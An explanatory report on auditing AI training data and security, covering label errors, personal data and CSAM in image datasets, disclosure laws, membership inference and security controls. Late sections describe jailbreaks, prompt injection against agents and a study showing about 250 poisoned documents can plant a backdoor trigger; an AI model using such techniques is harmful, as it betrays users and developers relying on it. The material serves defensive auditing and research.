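The method depends on errors being rare and scattered. If one letter in a thousand is labeled "invoice", the model still learns what letters look like, and the mislabeled one stands out. In RVL-CDIP, the same mistakes recur throughout the collection, so the model learns them as if they were correct. One recurring page contains only a notice that an image is not available online, and most copies of it are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 copies in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with other labels.

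Using a more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. The most accurate of the 11 models gave the lowest estimate and detected the smallest share of errors, perhaps because it had learned the faulty labels most thoroughly.

The software can still help reviewers decide where to look first. When Larson and Leach ranked the test pages by how suspicious their labels seemed and took the top 4,719, between 34.5% and 40.0% had a bad label, about three times the rate in a random selection. But an auditor who reported the software's own estimate would have understated the problem by a factor of two to six.

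Having people review a random sample seems to give the best results for the effort. The earlier sample covered 4% of the collection, and its error rate was within a percentage point of the rate found by the full review of the training pages. The full review found 8.97% of labels wrong, or 10.45% with the mixed pages. The sample's rate was lower, and chance is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category notice patterns that are hard to see in a sample, though they say their own growing familiarity with the pages may explain part of the difference.

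### Do the data represent the intended use?

RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents in 16 categories, draws on one industry. Nearly all the documents are in English, almost all were scanned from paper, and none is later than 2006. Whether that is a fault depends on which documents someone wants to sort. Larson and Leach tested the effect of this narrowness by collecting 1,002 documents from other sources that fitted 12 of the categories. Models that use only the image of a page lost between 14 and 28 percentage points of accuracy on the new documents, while models that use the text lost only 3 to 4.

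A large collection may also contain less variety than its size suggests. About 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, including different copies of the same form. For product specifications, the share was 82.2%. A model can get these pages right by remembering them, so the test overstates how well it would handle unfamiliar documents. The rate was almost identical in the validation set, a third portion of the data, which suggests that the duplicates were in the collection before it was split, so splitting it again at random would not help.

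For systems that make decisions about people, auditors compare the people in the data with those the system will affect. A company's past applicants, for example, may differ from the people who will apply next year. The comparison requires information about age, sex or ethnicity. Many datasets lack this information, so someone has to collect or guess it, which creates privacy problems.

### Personal data in CommonPool

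DataComp CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, which researchers took from the public web and released in 2023. It is distributed as a list of links, and users run a script to download the images from the original websites. By early 2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times. Its makers intended it for academic research and warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, but its licence permits commercial use.

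Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for that sensitive data. In April 2025, they downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection (12.8 million entries). Software read any text in the images and flagged possible names, card numbers and other identifiers. It made many mistakes, such as taking random digits for account numbers, so the researchers inspected the flagged images themselves before counting anything.

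They found credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers (US identifiers for tax and benefits) and children's birth certificates. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and its caption gave the child's full name and condition.

The researchers estimated how many real people's résumés the collection contains by checking a sample one thousandth its size. A keyword search produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 downloaded successfully. Removing illegible pages and obvious fakes left 805. The researchers then searched for each person online, and accepted a match only if a public profile or news item shared the name and at least three other details, such as a job title or a graduation year. They matched 168, which suggests about 168,000 in the whole collection, and they put the range at 136,000 to 200,000. Their headline figure of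 "at least 136,000" is cautious because it is the bottom of that range, and because the keyword search misses some résumés and some real people have no public profile.

The researchers also checked CommonPool's main privacy measure, face blurring. The download script blurs faces by default, using locations that a face detector marked in advance, but users can turn the blurring off. The researchers ran a second detector on 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the first had found none, and human reviewers confirmed 854 of these. At that rate, the script would leave faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were very small, which makes the people harder to recognise, but some were large and clear.

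Auditors who work from a list of links can examine only what is still online at the time. When the researchers ran the script, 21.4% of CommonPool's links failed, although all had worked when its makers assembled the collection. Anyone who downloaded it earlier may still have pictures that the researchers could not see.

RVL-CDIP had the same problem on a smaller scale. Larson and Leach report that 15,956 of its pages, or 4.0%, contain sensitive personal data, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. They tried four commercial and open-source detectors on pages people had already checked. The best found 97% of the pages with Social Security numbers and the worst found 70%. All four failed to detect seven of the eleven kinds of data the team sought, such as home addresses as distinct from business ones. The team therefore marked the pages by hand and replaced the real details with invented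 ones. A document classifier gave the same answers before and after the change on all 445 résumés tested, so removing the real data seems to make very little difference to researchers.

Hong and colleagues argue that personal information does not lose legal protection just because it is on a public website. In their reading, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, still covers it. California's privacy law exempts much of what people have lawfully made public, but not, for example, a leaked database. They also argue that the duties under these laws can fall on a company that downloads the collection to train a model, as well as on the people who compiled it. Courts may interpret the laws differently.

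### How owners refuse consent

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined the same collection for signs that owners objected to copying. Owners have no single way to signal an objection, so the study checked for several signals.

| Signal | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | Search of captions, text in images and image metadata, in 47.7 million English entries | 2.55% had one, or about 122 million in the full collection |
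| Watermark | People inspected 955 random images | 11.1% had one, with a range of 9% to 13% |
| Terms of service | Two people read the terms of the 50 most common web domains | 60% of the entries from these domains came from sites that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors | Software read the files for the same domains | Where the file named OpenAI's crawler, it shut the crawler out completely for 93.1% of entries |

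Searches for copyright notices in captions, images and metadata turned up largely different entries, so an auditor who checked only one of them would miss many notices. Watermarks were hard to find automatically. When one detector reported a watermark, it was correct about 97% of the time on a standard test set but only 43% of the time on images from CommonPool, because the detectors tended to flag ordinary text as watermarks.

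These numbers do not all measure refusal. A copyright notice claims ownership and doesn't mention AI training, and a work without a notice can still be under copyright. The terms of service are closer to a refusal, but the 60% applies only to the 50 largest domains, which supply about 45% of the English entries. Many of those domains belong to hosting companies, whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the image. Nobody can check whether they do, because CommonPool records the address of the image file but not the address of the page that displayed it. Lee and colleagues recommend that future collections include the page address.

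An owner's refusal may make no difference. Robots.txt instructions name particular crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. CommonPool's download script doesn't use any of those names, so it can fetch images from sites that have banned AI crawlers. Some owners also added their bans after Common Crawl, the web archive behind CommonPool, had copied their pages.

CommonPool's makers release links to the pictures instead of hosting them, so each user becomes responsible for the copying. Lee and colleagues worry that users may not realise this and may assume that someone has already dealt with consent. The legality of such copying is a separate dispute. Lee and colleagues cite American cases against Anthropic and Meta in which judges treated training on copyrighted works as fair use, but the alleged use of pirated copies remained contentious. An auditor therefore has to ask how a company obtained its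 data as well as how it used them.

### A historical case: LAION-5B

CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, contained about 5.85 billion links to images. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled the dataset and released it in 2022, and developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

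Child-protection organisations hold databases of "hashes", short fingerprints computed from known abuse images. Researchers should not view or keep such images, so Thiel compared hashes of the images in LAION-5B with these databases. Some kinds of hash match only an identical file, while others also match altered copies. Thiel also searched for images similar to the known ones and used software classifiers to find new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any of the abuse images and reported the links to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada.

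The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that researchers had examined more than 32 million entries and confirmed 1,008 images of child sexual abuse, which they thought was probably "a significant undercount". LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with a much larger set of about 16 million fingerprints and found 2,236 matches. It called this an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead. But fingerprints can only identify images that child-protection organisations already know about, so the limit does not cover unknown material, which nobody has counted.

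LAION had filtered the data before release. 404 Media reported that public chats among its leaders showed they had known such images might get through. In a story carried by Fortune (2023), Thiel traced the problem to AI projects being "effectively rushed to market" in a very competitive field.

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added in its statement (LAION, 2023) that European law required the immediate deletion of the abuse data. LAION complained that it had first heard of the findings from a journalist a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION argued that it could have acted sooner with earlier notice.

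LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion links. It removed all 2,236 matches, along with links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information. It also removed about 65 million entries that its own software rated as very likely unsafe and whose captions contained suspicious words. The software had given nearly all the matches an unsafe rating above 0.99 out of 1. LAION concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough, and advised anyone who collects images from the web to get fingerprint lists from child-protection organisations first.

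LAION could not recall the copies that others had already made. It urged their holders to delete them or remove the same entries, but could not check whether they did. Responsibility for removals had also been unclear before the scandal. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's creators replied that this was up to the website that hosted the pictures.

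Cleaning the dataset also left models already trained on it unchanged. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire image generators trained on LAION-5B and stop distributing them where feasible. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), Runway removed one of these models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face around when the dataset was re-released, about eight months after the report.

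## How can an auditor learn what a model was trained on if the data are withheld?

Outsiders could audit RVL-CDIP and CommonPool because anyone can download them. Companies that sell large models rarely show outsiders their training data, because they regard the details as competitively sensitive and a precise list might help copyright owners sue them. An auditor without the data can read what the company must publish by law, or test whether the finished model behaves as if it was trained on particular material.

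### What companies must disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template, issued with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), asks for:

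- the amount of text, images, audio and video;
- the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and AI-generated data;
- the steps taken to respect owners' opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The aim is to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, but the Act does not require a list of works. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the AI Office for accepting broad ranges instead of exact sizes. Text has three ranges, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another.

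OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed form can reveal. OpenAI ticked the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and named only one dataset, Common Crawl. It identified its crawler, GPTBot, and gave a collection period of about March 2013 to May 2026. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed types of site, such as "legal and government resources". A newspaper can't tell from this whether its articles are in the data, but ChatGPT users can learn that OpenAI may have trained the model on their conversations, depending on their settings.

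In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) devised 242 checks for grading developers' public summaries of their training content on transparency and usefulness. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade, one of which Microsoft had not labelled as a public summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues this work, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, the best came from smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all received C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness.

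These grades are the researchers' own and do not determine whether a summary complies with the law. The researchers score optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers who fill them in. A provider that uses only licensed data can get a high grade while disclosing little, because the template calls for less information about such data. The graders see only the documents, so even an A+ does not confirm that a summary is true.

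AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the main omissions in the public summaries. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but did not give the version. Each version is a dated collection that an outsider could search for a particular page. Some wording was too vague to check, such as a statement that a company "may use" a method of filtering illegal content.

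The Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and requires only a "high-level summary" of the training datasets. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the first disclosures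 from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and left out details of individual datasets. xAI has challenged the law, and a federal judge refused to temporarily block it. On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that refusal. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November.

### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a developer used particular data to train a model. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an attack on privacy. One of the paper's examples used hospital discharge records, where learning that a record was in the training data could compromise a patient's privacy. Auditors can use the same test to investigate the developer. Models usually predict text they were trained on better than similar text they have not seen, and the test relies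 on this difference.

1. **Score the document.** The auditor feeds the document to the model and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. A common score is perplexity:

   perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gives each token. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

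2. **Score comparison documents.** Simple or formulaic text has low perplexity in almost any model, so one score means little. The auditor also scores similar documents that are known to be absent from the training data.

3. **Set a threshold.** The auditor calculates how unusual the suspect document's score would be for an unused document:

   p-value = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of comparison documents, and k is the number of them with a familiarity score at least as high as the suspect document's. If there are 99 comparison documents and none scores as high, the p-value is 0.01. The auditor flags the suspect document if its p-value is at or below a limit chosen in advance.

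4. **State the false-positive rate.** This is the share of unused documents that the test wrongly flags. With a limit of 0.01 it is at most 1%, provided that the comparison is fair.

### From false positives to false discoveries

A test with a 1% false-positive rate can still produce an unreliable list of the documents used in training. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 documents, and the developer used 200 of them. If the test detects half of the used documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 100 documents that were used and 98 that were not.

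| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Unused | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

Of the 198 documents on the publisher's list, 98 (49.5%) are false alarms. If the developer had used 5,000 of the documents, the same test would correctly flag 2,500 and wrongly flag only 50. The publisher does not know in advance how many the developer used.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged documents. A standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank r that satisfies

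p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / m

Here m is the number of documents tested and q is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept. The auditor flags every document up to that rank.

With q at 10%, a list of 198 documents would need p-values no higher than 0.00198, so the publisher's limit of 0.01 was about five times too lenient. A list of 50 would need p-values of 0.0005 or less. About five of the 9,800 unused documents would pass that limit by chance, so about 45 of the 50 would be correct. This list is far more reliable, but it includes only about 45 of the used documents instead of 100. The publisher also needs at least 1,999 comparison documents, because a smaller set cannot produce a p-value as low as 0.0005.

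The 10% is an average over many such audits, so a particular list may contain more false alarms. A document's presence on the list also does not mean there is a 90% chance that the developer used it.

### One document, a collection or a subset

*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) uses this procedure in a framework that separates three questions: whether the developer used a particular document, whether a collection as a whole shows signs of use, and which documents in the collection the developer probably used.

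A single document is hard to test because only a few of its passages may have left a trace in the model. The auditor splits the document into passages and combines several scores for each, using weights learned from documents whose status is already known. Each passage gets a p-value, which the auditor converts to cot(πp) before averaging so that a few passages with very low p-values have a large influence. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0 and one of 0.001 becomes about 318, so a document with seven passages at 0.5 and an eighth at 0.001 scores about 40. Averaging 1 − p instead would give 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. The auditor then compares the document's score with those of known unused documents, as in step 3.

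To test a collection, the auditor compares its documents' scores with those of documents not used in training. The test statistic is twice the average gap between scores in different groups, minus the average gap between scores within each group. The auditor then shuffles documents between the groups many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large. This can detect weak evidence spread over many documents, even if no single document stands out. For the third question, the auditor applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the documents' p-values.

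Niu and colleagues tested the framework on models whose training data they knew. In the table, "fine-tuning" means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of data. The last two columns are for collections of 30 to 100 documents, half of which had been used.

| Material | Used documents detected at a 1% false-positive rate | Collections detected | Used documents listed, with q at 10% |
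|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, from initial training | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic text, from fine-tuning | 15.2% | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, from fine-tuning | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

The framework did better than the simpler methods at this false-positive rate. Perplexity alone detected only 4.2% of the used papers. But identifying which items in a collection were used is much harder than showing that some were. Even when the model had trained on every paper in a collection, the procedure listed only 11% to 13% of them. The medical records were easier to identify, perhaps because fine-tuning made two passes over them, which may leave a stronger trace than a single pass in a huge training run.

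In these main experiments, the false discovery rate stayed below 10%. It exceeded 10% in one variation on the medical data, where the comparison set had too many long answers and few of the tested records had been used in training.

The study also covered books, but only for the first question. It treated 105 books published by 2021 as probably used for training and 60 from 2023 as unused. A serious objection to this design is that the two groups differ in age as well as in whether the model trained on them.

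### The missing comparison set

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this problem affects nearly every membership inference test on a commercial model. To know the false-positive rate, an auditor has to know how the same model would have responded to the document if it hadn't been trained on it. Retraining a large model to find out is too expensive, and outsiders don't have the rest of the training data. Auditors therefore use imperfect substitutes for this comparison.

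A model cannot have trained on texts published after its training ended, but these texts mention new events and may differ in topic or style. The model could therefore predict older articles more accurately without having trained on them. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces these differences, but it tests only material published shortly before the cut-off, which the developer may not have collected. Published cut-off dates can also be inaccurate.

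An author can't prove that a model was trained on a published book by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the book and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because the books' publication led reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages to use that name.

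Niu and colleagues accept that their guarantees require a fair comparison. They calculate that if the actual distribution of scores differs from a fair one by at most δ, the limits on their error rates rise by at most δ. If q is 10% and δ is 0.05, the false discovery rate could reach 15%, but an auditor of a closed model cannot measure δ directly. Niu and colleagues advise auditors to document where the comparison texts came from and to repeat the test with other plausible sets. They also suggest using texts published after the model's release, but this brings back the problem that newer texts can differ from older ones. Their own experiments on papers and medical records avoided this problem by using similar documents that had been held out of training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a low error rate in such an experiment on one model does not establish the error rate on another.

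A better solution is to create the comparison set before publication. A publisher can hide a random nine-digit number, called a canary, in each article. An auditor later ranks the real number among other possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the article, the real number is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%. The auditor therefore knows the false-positive rate without retraining the model, as long as the number is truly random and has not influenced other pages. Watermarks work similarly. The owner uses a secret random key to favour certain words slightly, and the auditor looks for the same pattern in the model's output.

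If a text is already online without a canary or watermark, Zhang and colleagues recommend trying to extract it from the model word for word. If a short prompt makes the model produce a long, distinctive passage, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A plot summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn the plots from Wikipedia.

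### Tracing data used for fine-tuning

A developer can try to hide its use of a dataset by rewriting the text before training on it. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with real conversations between patients and doctors. The imagined developer claimed to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. An ordinary membership test supported this false claim. It gave the real conversations a score of 0.411 and the ChatGPT ones 0.115, where a lower score suggests use in training. The ChatGPT text was simpler, so the model could predict it more easily.

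Huang and colleagues collect many samples of the model's output and compare them with each candidate dataset in meaning and word choice. Some of the dataset's distinctive vocabulary survived both rewriting and distillation, in which a second model learns from the first. In tests on medical and legal data, their method outperformed existing ones. It needs only the model's outputs, but it shows only that those outputs resemble a dataset, so the dataset's owner still has to rule out an independent source with a similar style. The method could also help attackers extract private data.

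*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that looks inside the model, which requires white-box access. The researchers train a separate model on the suspect dataset alone and record how strongly it associates each keyword with each label. They then check whether the audited model has similar associations. On average, this test beat four others, and it worked best when the datasets differed clearly in their language. The experiments used programs that sort text into categories, such as emotions, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

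### What weight can the evidence bear in a dispute?

A canary, a watermark or a long verbatim passage can support a direct claim that the developer trained on the material. None of them necessarily shows how the developer obtained its copy, which matters if the dispute is about piracy.

An ordinary membership test can justify further investigation but rarely proves that a record was used in training. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) considered how an accused company might respond before a judge or jury. They found that tests often flag unused records that closely resemble used ones, and the company could demonstrate these errors to discredit the auditor. A positive result for a whole collection has a similar weakness. It shows that the collection's scores differ from those of the comparison documents, but the difference could be due to training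 or to something else, such as topic or date.

A negative result is only weak evidence that the company did not train its model on a text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the framework by Niu and colleagues missed about 84% of the scientific papers that the model had trained on.

An auditor who relies on a membership test should disclose how many documents they tested, where the comparison set came from and what error limit they chose beforehand. The result can then help persuade a court or regulator to demand the developer's records of the data it collected.

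## How do auditors assess the security of an AI system?

Security auditors try to find out whether an outsider or a dishonest employee could steal an AI system, tamper with it or misuse it. They examine how well the organisation protects its models and its users' data, how well the deployed system resists attack, and the integrity of data and software from suppliers. They need separate evidence for each, because a company can be strong in one area and weak in another.

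Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of leading AI developers should cover four categories of risk. One is information security, which includes risks such as the theft of a model or user data. The others are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and social effects such as addiction. In each category, they want auditors to check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

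### Model weights and user data

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer couldn't get the copy back. Theft is a concern only when the weights are private, and Brundage and colleagues limit their framework to such models.

An auditor reads the access rules, the list of accounts that can open the model's weights, the logs of who opened them, and the reports on earlier incidents. The list should include programs as well as people, since the software that makes backups or serves the model to customers also needs access. To test the rules, the auditor can pick employees who left during the year and check when their accounts were closed. A tester can also try, with permission, to move a harmless decoy file out of the protected storage and see whether anyone notices.

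Interviews can reveal undocumented practices. The auditor might ask engineers how they get access in an emergency, and ask the security team what they did after the last alarm. The auditor also checks that employees such as support staff can open only the user records their work requires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover hardware and governance as well as software, because good passwords give little protection if the wrong people can enter the data centre or approve exceptions.

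### The deployed system

Attackers can also attack a system through its normal inputs. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read while working for someone else. Prompt injection is especially dangerous with AI agents, which act through other software, because the hidden instructions can make an agent misuse any permission it has.

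The auditor reads the list of the system's tools and permissions, the design documents and the results of earlier attacks. The tests should target the whole product, since filters and permission checks often sit outside the model. The auditor wants to know how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful one could do. The potential damage is often easier to establish. For example, if an email assistant can't send anything without the user's approval, an attacker who fools the assistant still needs the user to approve the email.

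Auditors can ask staff who reads reports of new attacks, how fast they can switch off a tool, and which known weaknesses they have decided to accept. Outside testing can also help developers. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems before release and that the developers then fixed them.

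### Suppliers

AI companies depend on datasets, code libraries and business software that other people made. The auditor reads the inventory of suppliers, the contracts and the record of what each product can access. As a simple test, the auditor can compare the software running with the version the company approved, or look for connections missing from the inventory. Purchasing staff can say who approves a new tool and whether anyone asks what data it will access.

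*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) gives an example of flaws spreading through shared technology. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol and, in controlled experiments, got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Vendors had released fixes for the five flaws the firm had identified publicly, but many it had reported privately were still unpatched. The firm did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. A company that uses such software therefore needs to know which products it has and whether they have received the fixes, and an auditor can check both.

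### Design and operation of a control

A security control is a procedure or technical measure meant to prevent or detect theft, tampering or misuse. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval before anyone gets access to model weights. The auditor first examines the rule's design, meaning whether it would prevent improper access if everyone followed it. The design is flawed if managers can approve their own requests or if access never expires. Auditors often follow one request from start to finish and note each point where somebody could get around the rule.

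The auditor then examines whether the control worked throughout the period. This requires records from different months, because a control can lapse when a key employee leaves or a team is rushing to release a product. Staff members' own statements that they follow the rule are the weakest evidence. Watching them work is better, though people are careful when observed. The auditor can also inspect records of past approvals, or repeat the control independently, for example by submitting a request that the system should refuse.

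A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes a security control that was documented but did not work. During tests, Anthropic's models reached the live systems of three outside organisations. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm it was working with. An auditor who read only the instructions would have concluded that the environment was isolated, but could have discovered the connection by trying to open an outside web page from inside it.

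### What a clean sample shows

Auditors often check a sample of records instead of all of them. Suppose an auditor draws 60 grants of access at random from the year's records and finds that every one followed the rule. The breach rate could still be above zero, since a few improper grants might have escaped the sample. To find an upper limit, the auditor looks for the rate r at which a clean sample would be a 5% coincidence:

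(1 − r)^60 = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a sample of 60 contains no breaches, the true breach rate is below about 4.9% at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of 5%. One breach among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%.

This is a good result for many purposes. If the breaches are clerical, such as a missing signature on a request that deserved approval, a rate of a few per cent may do little harm. The result is much less comforting if somebody is trying to steal the weights. If the company made 2,000 grants in the year, the sample is compatible with more than 90 improper ones, and a thief may need only one. A sample of 60 has a 3% chance of including a single improper grant among the 2,000. The auditor would have to check 1,900 grants to have a 95% chance.

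A bigger sample solves only part of the problem, because the calculation describes the average access grant, while an attacker looks for the account with the most power and the least supervision. The weak point may also be missing from the records the auditor sampled, since a shared password or a supplier's connection can give access that nobody granted through the official procedure.

Auditors can respond by using software to check every grant against the rule, which is often practical because the records are digital. They can also examine all the most powerful accounts by hand and have testers look for ways around the procedure. The clean sample is still useful evidence that employees generally follow the rule.

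### Certificates, penetration tests and benchmarks

Companies often answer questions about security with a certificate or report based on a general standard. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls, and reviews and improves them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller checks in between. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to managing AI, including responsibilities, data and how the organisation assesses a system's effects on people.

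SOC 2 is an American form of report in which an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three months and a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures they found.

In a penetration test, the company and the testers agree on targets, dates and limits, and the testers then try to break in. An attack-success benchmark automatically runs a fixed set of attacks, such as jailbreaks or prompt injections, against a model or product and measures the share that succeed.

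| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 certificate | The organisation has a working system for managing security risks within the stated scope | That a skilled attacker would fail, or that anything outside the scope is secure |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The described controls were well designed and worked during the period, apart from any listed failures | That the company described every control it needs, or that the controls still work |
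| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has a system for managing its AI work | That a particular model is safe or hard to attack |
| Penetration test | A way in exists, if the testers find one | That no way in exists, if they find none |
| Attack-success benchmark | How often known attacks work on this version, compared with other versions or models | How the system would resist a new attack, or whether the company protects its weights |

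A reader of a certificate should first check its scope. A certificate that covers only the cloud service customers use may not apply to the research computers where the company keeps its newest weights. The company usually proposes the scope, and in a SOC 2 audit it also writes the description of its own system. Treating a certificate with a narrow scope as proof that the entire company is secure would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

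In a penetration test, testers try to break into the system. If they succeed, they have proved that a weakness exists, and the company can fix it. If they fail, the test shows only that they didn't get in with the time, skill and permission they had. A failed attempt is stronger evidence of security if the testers were good and had few restrictions, so the report should state those conditions.

A low score on an attack benchmark can also give false comfort, because real attackers can try again. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

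1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The figure might be lower because real attempts are not fully independent, or higher because an attacker learns from failures while the attacks in a benchmark stay the same. Developers can also train a model to resist the listed attacks without making it much harder to attack in other ways. The benchmark is still a cheap way to check that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness, which an annual certificate can't do.

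None of these kinds of evidence replaces the others. A buyer who wants to know whether a company would notice a thief could start with the SOC 2 report, then ask for a recent penetration test that covered the storage of the weights, and ask whether the security team detected the testers. A buyer assessing an agent that reads customers' email would need results from test attacks on that product. In both cases, the findings go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release, and automatic monitoring of settings that can change from day to day.

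### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also add material to the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend, which is called data poisoning. One possible result is a backdoor, a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers are unlikely to use the trigger by chance.

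*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports that the number of corrupted documents in a language model's initial training data matters much more than their percentage. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more text. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 corrupted documents were enough to poison the model at every size. For the largest model, those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

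Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Their main experiments used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish. It is less clear that so few documents could teach a model something more complicated, such as writing subtly unsafe code. The leading commercial models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the attacker's documents would have to survive the developer's filtering. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that a huge dataset would dilute a small amount of corrupted text.

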